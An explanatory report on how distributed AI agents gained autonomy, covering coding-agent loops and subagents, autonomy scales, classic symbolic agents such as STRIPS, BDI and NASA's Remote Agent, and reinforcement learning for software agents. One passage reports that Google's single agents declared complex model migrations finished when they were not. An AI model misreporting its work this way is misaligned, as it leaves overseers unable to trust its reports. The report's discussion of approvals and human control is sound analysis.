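# Rising autonomy in distributed AI agents: the roles of machine learning, knowledge representation and logical reasoning

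## What are distributed AI agents, and what makes them autonomous?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action toward a goal, and carries it out. Distributed AI agents, together called a multi-agent system, are several such programs that work at the same time, each with partial information and some control over its own actions. Researchers were already building these systems from hand-written rules in the 1980s. Most current agents use a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to choose their actions. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent, or a group of agents, decides and acts without human intervention. It draws on machine learning, knowledge representation and logical reasoning.

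### One agent, then six

Suppose a company wants to move its billing program, which has 300 files, from Python to TypeScript, another programming language. Engineers call this a migration. A developer gives one agent the folder and asks for the new version.

The agent then works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the language model, called the harness, combines the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text, the prompt. The model replies with either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request for a specific operation such as listing a folder, editing a file or running a test. Because the model only produces text, the harness performs the operation, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats,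 sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until a reply contains no tool call. That reply ends the turn and returns control to the developer.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by this loop. Under its definition, a model that answers a prompt once is not an agent, because it has no chance to look at the outcome and try something else.

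Every tool call in the loop lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). Codex replaces the history with a summary when it grows too long, but across 300 files a summary may drop something that matters. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe similar trouble at Google when moving machine-learning models from one programming framework, TensorFlow, to another, JAX. On long jobs, their single agents lost track of the context or reported complex models as finished when they were not.

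Suppose the company tries again with six agents. One of them, the orchestrator, reads the program, splits the 300 files into five batches and starts a subagent for each. Each subagent runs its own loop with its own context window. The orchestrator waits for them all to finish and combines their results. If one subagent discovers that a date-handling library has no TypeScript equivalent, the other four will each waste time discovering the same thing unless it records this in shared memory, a store that several agents can read and write. Google's system uses ordinary files for this, containing the plan, the progress so far and debugging notes. It also adds a separate planner agent and gives work to its coding agents one at a time rather than in parallel. Nikolov and colleagues report that migrations went 6.4 to 8 times faster than before.

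Other migrations have used far more than six agents. Anthropic (2026) describes one of its developers, Mike Krieger, using hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Another, Jarred Sumner, moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, to the Rust language. That migration involved a million lines, took under two weeks and cost about $165,000 at list prices.

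### Leaders, peers and strangers

An orchestrator and its subagents form a hierarchy, usually a shallow one. In OpenAI's Codex, at most six agent threads can be open at once by default, and a subagent cannot start subagents of its own, according to the feature's documentation, *Subagents*. Letting subagents start their own can turn one broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation and raise costs accordingly.

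Agents can also work as peers without a leader. In early 2026, Carlini had sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). No agent assigned work to another. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the slower one to pick again. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, which took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

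The arrangement worked well as long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. But compiling the kernel was one giant task, and all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini responded by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random remainder with the new one, so that different agents met different bugs. Because no leader assigned the work, the agents could divide it only if the task had separate parts, and here a human had to create them.

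In both of these arrangements one owner controls every agent, but when a shopper's purchasing agent deals with a shop's sales agent, the two have different owners. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that binds all the agents involved: one organisation governs everything, several organisations accept common rules, or the agents meet in an open environment with no common authority. Anthropic's *Project Deal* fits the second type, because the agents had different owners but a single company ran the market. Each of 69 employees had an agent that bought and sold belongings on their behalf with a $100 budget. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, is closer to the open type. Its agents could check in for flights and work through companies' customer-service systems, and there was no register of whom they might deal with.

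None of this was common by mid-2026. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted often had several agents but seldom connected them on purpose, with coding the main exception.

### Autonomy over what?

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) uses the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition of autonomy, under which agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their actions and internal state. Reid and colleagues define autonomy more simply, as the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. It is high when the agent decides and executes alone and low when it often pauses for approval.

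The words "or others" matter when there are several agents. A subagent in the billing migration may run all day without human input, so under the 2026 definition it is highly autonomous. Under the 1995 definition it is much less autonomous, because the orchestrator directs it. A group can therefore be very autonomous even when most of its members are not.

"Without human intervention" is also too coarse, because a human might intervene in at least four decisions: what the goal is, what plan to follow, which action to take next, and when to stop. People can keep some of these decisions and hand over the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured part of this split in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model read the session transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the person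 or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. These percentages are rough because they depend on the model's classifications, but the gap is too large to be due to rounding.

| | Goal | Plan | Each action | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Claude Code session (Anthropic) | User | Mostly the user | Mostly the agent | The agent ends its turn; the user can interrupt |
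| Google's migrations (Nikolov and colleagues) | Engineers | Planner agent, with guidance that engineers supervise | Coding agent | Coding agent reports completion; orchestrator can retry, skip or abort |
| Compiler project (Carlini) | Carlini | Each agent for itself | Each agent, with no approval step | Carlini; the loop has no end |

Unlike the other systems, the compiler project let its agents decide nearly everything except whether they were finished, because the harness started a new session whenever one ended. One agent did stop, by accidentally killing the process that ran its loop. A coding agent left to itself eventually stops to ask a question or report progress. Taking that decision away let these agents run for two weeks without a human at the keyboard, so having less discretion over when to stop (the last column) made them more independent overall.

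### What agents can do and what people let them do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. An agent that can only do arithmetic but runs unattended in the background all day has more autonomy than one that scores very well on tests but must consult its user before every action. Granted autonomy is the freedom that people give an agent in practice.

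Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that agents are given less autonomy than they can handle. Half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth, whereas one would expect jumps when new models came out if capability alone set the limit. The inference is reasonable but hardly conclusive because, as Anthropic points out, the product was improving and people were attempting more ambitious tasks over the same months. A model from late 2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human nearly five hours, but this adds little support because it measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

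Users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking each action in advance and start watching for trouble instead. Some of the difference may come from the default settings, which require approval for every action until the user changes them, but this would also show that defaults can limit autonomy regardless of what the model can do.

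### One scale, many agents

Feng and colleagues turn their argument into five levels, named after the role left to the user. In the billing migration they would look roughly like this:

1. Operator: the developer plans and directs the rewriting, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and both write code, and the developer can take over any part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the developer about preferences, such as which date library to use.
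4. Approver: the agent comes back only when it needs a password, a way past some obstacle, or permission for a consequential step.
5. Observer: the developer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. The same role name can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) prints Feng and colleagues' scale alongside a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the roles belong to the AI rather than the human. A "consultant" in the 2023 scale is an AI that takes part only when a human calls on it, which is close to the opposite of what the word means in Feng and colleagues' scale.

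Assigning an agent a level of autonomy is harder than describing the levels. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on test tasks without help, then gradually increasing user involvement until it succeeds. The less help it needs, the higher its level. An agent designed to ask permission would presumably stall in the first round, so the test does reflect design. But an agent that is bad at the tasks would also get a low level, so the result depends partly on capability, which the framework was meant to keep separate from autonomy.

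A single autonomy level has worse problems when there are many agents. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a subagent's user is normally the orchestrator. Five subagents could all be at level 2, in constant discussion with their orchestrator, while no person looks at any of it. The level also doesn't measure how much work falls on the human. Approving one agent's actions is manageable, but in Codex, requests can arrive from agents whose work the user is not currently viewing. If each of five subagents asks a question every ten minutes, the developer gets one every two minutes, each about a different part of the program. According to OpenAI's documentation, a new subagent also inherits the approval settings of the session that started it, so a developer who waives approvals once has waived them for the whole group.

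Feng and colleagues recognize that groups differ from individuals, observing that a system made up entirely of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while one made up entirely of level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts with four separate dimensions of authority, which seems more promising, but it too combines them into a single five-level scale. For a group, a table of who decides what is probably more useful than any single number.

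### What works, what is the case, what follows

An agent that nobody is instructing still has to choose its next step, and machine learning helps it choose one that usually works. A learning program adjusts its internal numbers based on examples or trial and error, instead of following rules that a person wrote. A language model trained on enormous amounts of text and code can therefore propose a TypeScript version of a Python file that appears nowhere in its training data. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in agents to training in which an automatic check, such as a software test, determines which attempts earn a reward. Learned choices can still be wrong. In Google's early trials, the agent called functions that did not exist, wrote in inconsistent styles, and often produced code that would not build.

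Knowledge representation is the form in which facts, rules and past experience are stored so that a program can use them. Google's engineers gave their agents playbooks, plain text files that record, among other things, small differences between TensorFlow and JAX. In one common component, a constant that TensorFlow sets to 0.001 by default is 0.00001 in JAX, so a literal translation would run without errors but give slightly different numbers. The migration plan is also a knowledge representation, in which every step lists its files, its instructions, the steps it depends on and the condition for completing it. Writing this information down also lets one agent use what another has found, which would otherwise be lost when the other agent's context window is gone.

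Logical reasoning derives conclusions that must be true if the premises are. If the invoice file relies on the tax file, and the tax file relies on the date file, then the date file has to move first. This follows without any experience of past migrations, and a learned guess could only make it less certain. Nikolov and colleagues therefore found such dependencies with Kythe, a tool that works them out from the structure of the code, rather than with their agents, because Kythe's answers were fast, cheap and the same every time. A compiler similarly rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, however plausible the code looks. But such checks can only catch faults covered by the rules and tests that people have supplied. Bun's Rust version compiled and passed the entire existing test suite before it joined the main codebase, yet nineteen faults that the old version did not have came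 to light afterwards.

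## What could agents do with hand-written knowledge and rules?

Before agents could learn how to choose their actions, people had to write down what each agent knew and how it should use that knowledge. Between about 1970 and 2000, researchers used this approach to build agents that could plan, divide up work and keep working when circumstances changed. Each advance let agents make a decision that a human operator used to make, but someone first had to write the description the agent needed to make it.

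### Working out the order of actions

To make a robot rearrange some boxes, a person could write out every movement in order. With STRIPS, a program from the Stanford Research Institute, the person only had to describe the goal and the available actions, and the program worked out the order. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each action by its preconditions (what has to be true before the robot can do it) and its effects (one list of facts to add and another to delete).

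In their example, the robot is at place a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. There are two kinds of action:

- Go from x to y. The robot must be at x. Afterwards it is at y and no longer at x.
- Push a box from x to y. The robot and the box must both be at x. Afterwards both are at y and neither is at x.

STRIPS reasons partly backwards. Moving C requires a push, and the push requires the robot to be at c, so the robot has to go there first. The finished plan has three actions:

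| | Robot | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c |
| Go from a to c | c | b | c |
| Push C from c to b | b | b | b |
| Push B from b to k | k | k | b |

The goal doesn't specify C's destination, and STRIPS leaves it open until it finds that the robot must be at b to push B. It then chooses b as C's destination, which gets the robot there without a separate trip.

The published version of the paper, by Fikes and Nilsson (1971), includes a harder problem, a light switch too high for the robot to reach. STRIPS took 113 seconds to find a six-action plan, in which the robot needlessly climbs onto a box and off again, then pushes the box to the switch and climbs onto it. The real robot couldn't climb boxes, so this tested only the planning. Fikes and Nilsson warn that STRIPS would fail on problems too far beyond its known abilities, because the number of combinations to search grows too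 fast.

The add and delete lists were a way around the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. An earlier planner by Green treated planning entirely as logical proof. But logic alone doesn't imply that B stays at b when the robot goes to c. Green's system therefore needed an explicit statement that objects stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove B's position again after every move. Ten kinds of action and twenty kinds of fact make 200 combinations, and well over a hundred of them would need such a statement, because most actions leave most facts unchanged.

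STRIPS treats any fact missing from an action's lists as unchanged. This saved enough work for it to solve a three-box problem that Green's planner could not, and planning research often followed the STRIPS representation for many years, as Fikes and Nilsson later recalled. But the shortcut depends on the author listing every change an action causes. If B were on top of C, pushing C would move B too, but the program would still place B at b unless the author had thought of that case. STRIPS also assumes that only its own actions change the world, which is no longer true once a second robot enters the room.

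### Deciding who does what

With several agents, somebody also has to assign the work. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, replaces the dispatcher with a negotiation among the agents, which Smith calls nodes. Smith simulated a network that tracks vehicles over a large area, in which some nodes have sensors but little computing power and others have the reverse. A typical exchange has four steps:

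1. Announcement: node 25 needs sensor data, so it broadcasts a short description of the task. The message also specifies who may bid (nodes with sensors in area A), what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and sensors) and the deadline.
2. Bid: node 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors.
3. Award: node 25 gives node 42 the contract and names the two sensors it should use.
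4. Report: node 42 sends back its results, either in stages or all at the end.

Node 25 is the manager of this task and node 42 is the contractor, but any node can play either role. Node 42 could split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again. New nodes can join just by listening for announcements. Managers and contractors also choose each other. Sensor nodes bid to the nearest manager, and managers pick a set of bidders that covers their area with a suitable mix of sensors.

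The bidding can still produce a poor result. Suppose there are two tasks and two agents, each agent can take only one task, and the costs are as follows:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 3 |
| Task B | 4 | 9 |

If a manager announces task A first and takes the lowest bid, agent 1 wins with a bid of 2. That leaves task B for agent 2 at a cost of 9, for a total of 11. Giving A to agent 2 and B to agent 1 would have cost the group 3 + 4 = 7, which is one more for A but five less for B.

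No agent made a mistake, but a bid includes only what the task would require of the bidder, not what the group loses when that bidder is no longer free for other work. Announcing B first would happen to fix this case, since agent 1 would win it with a bid of 4. Letting agent 1 see both announcements and choose the task with its lower bid would not help, because it would still choose A. To find out that agent 1 should take B, someone has to compare both agents' figures for both tasks, and collecting them in one place brings back the central coordinator that Smith wanted to avoid. Smith recommends the protocol for problems that split into fairly independent subtasks with little need for global information. Tasks that compete for the same agent are not independent in this sense. Fixed bidding rules also cannot improve with experience, whereas agents that learn to divide work might.

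The protocol also relies on honest bids, an assumption Wooldridge and Jennings call veracity. This is reasonable when one owner controls every node, but less so when a bidder's owner would profit from winning.

### When to keep to a plan

STRIPS assumes when it plans that the world will stay as described. But at an airport, for example, the wind can shift while a computer is still working out the best landing order. An ordinary program would ignore the change. One using classical decision theory would recalculate after every change, but the situation might well change again before it finished.

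*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) takes an intermediate approach. Its agents store beliefs (information about the world), desires (objectives, which may conflict) and intentions (the courses of action the agent has currently chosen). These words name parts of a program, and using them doesn't require any view about whether machines have minds. Wooldridge and Jennings cite Shoham's example of a light switch, which can consistently be described as passing current whenever it believes that we want it to, although this description adds nothing useful because we already understand the device.

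OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport when Rao and Georgeff wrote, had one such agent for each arriving aircraft. Suppose the agent for flight QF003 receives a new landing time of 19:01. The message goes into a queue of events, and the interpreter, the loop that runs the agent, handles it like this:

1. The interpreter reads the queue and lists the options. These come from plans that people wrote in advance, each marked with the event that triggers it and the conditions under which it applies. Here they might include changing speed or lengthening the flight path.
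2. It selects one or more options and adds them to the agent's intentions.
3. It carries out a single action from those intentions, such as requesting a lower speed.
4. It adds any new outside events to the queue, perhaps a fresh wind report.
5. It drops whatever the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve, and starts again.

Commitment saves work when the wind report arrives. In OASIS, another agent, the sequencer, sets the landing order for all the aircraft. It keeps to this order until every aircraft has landed or it believes that the next one cannot land at its assigned time. If the wind changes but all the times are still achievable, the sequencer does not recalculate. Ten aircraft can land in over 3.6 million orders, whereas checking whether the next one will be on time takes a single comparison. However, the sequencer may miss a better order that the new wind has made possible.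 The method also depends on detecting important changes with little computation, and Rao and Georgeff assume that the agent can do so instantly.

Designers can choose how firmly an agent commits to its intentions. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intentions. A single-minded agent, such as the sequencer, will give up an intention when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent will also do so when its desires change. The agent, rather than the operator, then decides when to replan, under a policy a person set beforehand.

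OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once on live radar data. To make agents fast enough for this kind of work, Rao and Georgeff simplified their theory considerably. Their Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor dMARS store only facts about the present. Both systems select from a library of written plans instead of proving what to do, because a proof could take unlimited time.

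### Messages with an agreed meaning

A bid is useless unless the manager interprets it as the bidder intended. Smith's nodes had a common language, but programs written by different teams needed a standard one. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was an early-1990s attempt at one. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, give the example of an agent that wants the price of IBM shares. It sends a stock server a message of the type "ask-one", which contains the question and specifies its language and vocabulary. The server replies with a "tell" message giving the price as 114. Because the message type is separate from the content, other programs can route a message correctly even if they can't interpret its content.

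The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, developed a similar language and defined its message types in formal logic. An agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the statement and does not believe the receiver already has any knowledge of whether it is true. The sender must also intend the receiver to believe the statement, though the receiver is free not to. FIPA also standardised longer exchanges, including the contract net, so in principle one company's agent could bid for work from another's even if their programmers had never met.

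According to Labrou and Finin, systems that used the same language often could not work together. Much of the trouble came from mundane differences in how they named agents, registered services and read messages. The formal definitions of message types relied on logics that were often impossible to compute efficiently, so programmers tended to follow their own intuitions about what a type meant. It is also hard to see how anyone could check whether another company's agent holds the belief that "inform" requires. Labrou and Finin suggest that agreed sequences of messages might be more useful to developers, since these are visible from outside the agent.

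### Remote Agent takes over a spacecraft

NASA's Remote Agent was a single agent, but it combined planning, execution and fault diagnosis far from any operator. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) describes its planner as the first automatic one to operate in interplanetary space. At that distance, a radio signal takes over five minutes each way.

Spacecraft normally follow detailed, timed lists of commands, which a large team on the ground prepares. Remote Agent received goals instead, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain. It had three main parts:

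- The planner turned the goals into a schedule of activities, using constraints and rules of thumb that engineers had written.
- The executive broke each activity into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's other software and monitored the results.
- Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what state each component was in. If something had failed, it recommended a recovery.

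Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe on 17 May 1999. It produced a plan on board, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids while it could not communicate with Earth, and started the ion engine. The team also simulated a fault in which the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. When Remote Agent could not turn the camera off, it abandoned its plan and made another with the camera left on. There was also an unplanned test, because the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one used on the ground. The planner therefore had to solve a slightly different problem from the one in rehearsals, and it still produced a correct plan.

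Early the next morning, the engine kept running when Remote Agent should have shut it down. Two concurrent parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This could only happen if events occurred in a particular order, and they never had in thousands of chances on the ground. The team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete. They wrote a correction within hours, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it needed more testing. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight. Remote Agent ran it that Friday with the fault still in place and met the remaining objectives, although a separate software problem prevented it from completing the engine's start-up.

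This is good evidence that an agent with hand-written knowledge could run a real spacecraft for a day or so. The evidence on fault handling is weaker, because the team simulated all the planned failures and had chosen them in advance. NASA later tested a more powerful version of Livingstone on a satellite, again with simulated faults, according to *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*.

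The managers also granted this autonomy on strict terms. Ground controllers could disable Remote Agent with one command, and Nayak and colleagues consider this tight control important in persuading the managers. Bernard, a team member, told the journalist McHale that NASA was not ready to give software complete control of a spacecraft costing millions of dollars.

### The cost of writing it all down

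All these systems had the knowledge-acquisition problem, the difficulty of getting human expertise into a form that a program can use. The contract net specifies which fields a message has, but Smith admits that deciding what goes in them "remains the difficult task of the user". The user also has to supply procedures for ranking tasks and judging bids for every type of task.

The Remote Agent team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. Many of these were presumably ordinary programming errors rather than mistakes in the written knowledge, but Nayak and colleagues don't separate the two. Testing on realistic hardware was so slow that the team completed only ten runs in four weeks on one of the best test systems. As the flight approached, even known faults became risky to fix, since any change could break something that already worked. A review board rejected 18 of the 66 changes engineers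 proposed.

A better notation could make hand-written knowledge much quicker to change. Rao and Georgeff report that when the developers of an air-combat simulator replaced rules written in the programming language FORTRAN with BDI plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. Developers could add a new plan without rewriting the existing ones, but somebody still had to know the tactic and state it explicitly.

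Hand-written systems were also brittle, meaning that they could fail abruptly in conditions their designers had not expected. The tests of Remote Agent's planner assumed that turning the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes, but some turns took over an hour. Then the managers' new restrictions forced the team to compress a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities. In both cases the planner still followed its rules correctly, but it could spend all its allotted time searching without finding a plan. The team solved this by redesigning the two-day scenario to avoid the combinations that caused trouble. Remote Agent could not have adapted itself because, as Bernard told McHale, it could not learn.

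### What people could inspect and prove

Explicit knowledge had an advantage here because the engineers could read it. From the planner's model they worked out 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change, an analysis nobody could do by reading the billions of numbers inside a language model. They then ran 88 tests at, near and between those times. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at only about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for such a failure.

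Some behaviour could also be proved correct. STRIPS accepts a plan only after a theorem prover has derived the goal from the final state, so the plan will work if the descriptions of the world and the actions are accurate. Rao and Georgeff used model checking, which examines the possible behaviours of a formal model, to verify some properties of BDI agents from their commitment strategies.

However, Rao later acknowledged a large gap between the theory and the systems people built. Proof and model checking in these logics were so complex that working BDI programs treated beliefs, desires and intentions as ordinary data structures. A proof about an agent in the theory therefore did not automatically apply to the program used at the airport. Rao responded with AgentSpeak(L), a simple programming language based on PRS, with precise rules for what each program does.

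Remote Agent's deadlock shows why the gap mattered. The fault was in the executive's code, outside the model the planner worked from, so even a perfect plan could not have prevented it. Nayak and colleagues took the deadlock as a strong reason to pursue formal verification of critical flight software, because a proof has to cover every possible order of events, and thousands of ground trials had missed the one that caused the failure.

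## How does machine learning let an agent work longer without instructions?

Unlike Remote Agent, a language model gets most of its knowledge from text. That knowledge alone does not make it a dependable agent, so developers also let the model learn from its own attempts at tasks.

### What pretraining supplies

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To predict the next line of a program or a bug report well, the model has to learn a good deal about how software works. It also learns what people usually do next. After an error message that mentions line 40, the text often continues with someone looking at that line, so an agent built on the model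 will tend to open the file there, whereas in OASIS somebody had to write a plan for each such event.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions, but that alone did not make it a capable software agent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, in which an agent has to change the code until hidden tests pass. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three teams' results with the model before they trained it as an agent. It solved between 6.4% and 14.3% of the problems.

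One difficulty is that a plausible next step is not always correct. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) emphasises another, that small errors compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the result, it succeeds in only 37% of attempts when it repairs none of its mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, it succeeds in 90%.

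One remedy is to train the model to imitate successful runs, which can help a lot. One of the three teams raised its score from 14.3% to 40.2% with examples from a stronger model. But as Xu points out, an imitator that drifts slightly off course can end up in situations its examples never covered. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own mistakes during training and learn which continuations still lead to success.

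### Learning from eight attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check to compute the reward. Suppose the task is to fix a fault in the billing program that charges some customers twice. A typical round of training goes like this:

1. The training system gives the model the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests that will judge the result.
2. The model makes eight separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the program. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. One might begin by reproducing the double charge, while another edits the first suspicious file.
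3. The system runs the tests at the end of each attempt. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The system compares each reward with the rest of the group to compute the attempt's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that the tokens it produced in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. It ignores the text that came back from tools, because the model did not choose it.

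Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, use the standard formula for the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. A single success among eight would get +2.65, so rarer successes have a stronger effect.

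If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate that the model learns nothing from 43% of groups when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and from 66% when the chance is 5%. The agent therefore learns least from the tasks it is worst at.

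Trainers can deal with this by choosing tasks of the right difficulty. Du and colleagues had a model try each of their candidate tasks four times. It failed every attempt on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded every time on another 13.4%. They kept 2,699 tasks that it solved sometimes. In a smaller comparison, training on tasks from this set improved the agent, but training on a random sample of the unfiltered tasks did not. The right difficulty also changes as the agent improves. By the last pass through the tasks in one run, over half of the groups of attempts at the same task were all successes or all failures.

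Another solution is partial credit. Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the fraction of requested checks that an attempt passes, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. The reward drops to zero if the attempt breaks anything that used to work. Eight unsuccessful attempts can then still have different advantages. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, compared partial credit with pass-or-fail rewards for a model that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. The model solved 66.1% of held-out problems before training, 71.0% after training with pass-or-fail rewards, and 93.5% after training with rewards for partly complete proofs under otherwise identical settings.

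Every action in an attempt shares the same advantage, so the signal is still imprecise. If a successful attempt also opened three irrelevant files, opening them becomes more probable too. Over many attempts this should roughly cancel out, since useless actions also appear in failed attempts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, tried to make the signal more precise by having the model compare how well it debugged in its own attempts, but only among attempts with the same test result. This consistently improved results on two sets of software problems. Dividing credit is even harder when several agents act, as when training an orchestrator.

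This training takes a lot of computing. Attempts in one of Du and colleagues' runs averaged 15 minutes, and Mehta and colleagues' fairly small experiment needed nearly 14,000 attempts. Companies train on a much larger scale. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder was trained in 20,000 environments in parallel.

### Scores before and after

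The table compares each model before and after this kind of training. The first row comes from *Agent-RLVR* (2025), the Qwen3.5 rows from Du and colleagues, and the Kimi rows from Mehta and colleagues.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | SWE-bench Verified | 9.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B in the OpenHands harness | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B in the Claude Code harness | SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% | 68.2% |
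| Qwen3.5-35B in the OpenCode harness | SWE-bench Verified | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Bench Pro (harder problems across several files) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | DeepSWE (large new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 2025 result, since plain imitation brought the same model to 20.8%, only 1.6 points lower. The 2026 models were finished products that had already been trained a good deal, so those rows show only the gain from one more round of training. That gain can be small, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), where a short run raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%.

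The Kimi results are the most relevant to long, unattended work. SWE-Marathon's tasks would take an expert up to an estimated 400 hours, and the training included no tasks that long. However, the test has only 20 tasks, and the number solved rose from one to five, with a single attempt at each. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks are useful. The overall improvement is better supported than the SWE-Marathon gain, because chance would produce gains this large across the test sets less than one time in a thousand.

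### Looking first, checking afterwards

The trained agents also explore more before editing. Du and colleagues' agent in the OpenHands harness examined an average of 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports a similar change during training, from 27 searches and file reads before the first edit to 40. Du and colleagues' agent also reread a file after changing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%, and its attempts grew from about 47 steps to 83.

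Kimi K2.7 Code's median attempt on DeepSWE instead fell from 150 steps to 98. The reward in that experiment depended on passing the checks, not on how long the agent worked. Presumably, an agent that tends to stop too early therefore learns to keep working, and one that takes unnecessary steps learns to take fewer.

Mehta and colleagues compared pairs of attempts from before and after training to see where the extra successes came from. One task had 20 requirements, including a component with two functions built into it. Before training, the model wrote both functions but put them outside the component, and it passed 121 of 137 tests. After training, it put them inside and passed all 137. Another task asked for a program to decompress files, with no existing program to compare it with. The trained model first wrote a compressor, then checked that files were unchanged after being compressed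 and decompressed. Both examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they illustrate the new behaviors but don't show how common they are.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested error recovery directly on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They inserted a wrong action, then let the trained and untrained versions continue from the same point. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the trained version recovered and won 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the untrained one. On programming problems, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. Du and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Among attempts with a failed command, the share that eventually solved the task rose from 63.9% to 66.8% with training. Many failed commands are probably harmless slips that the untrained model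 could already fix.

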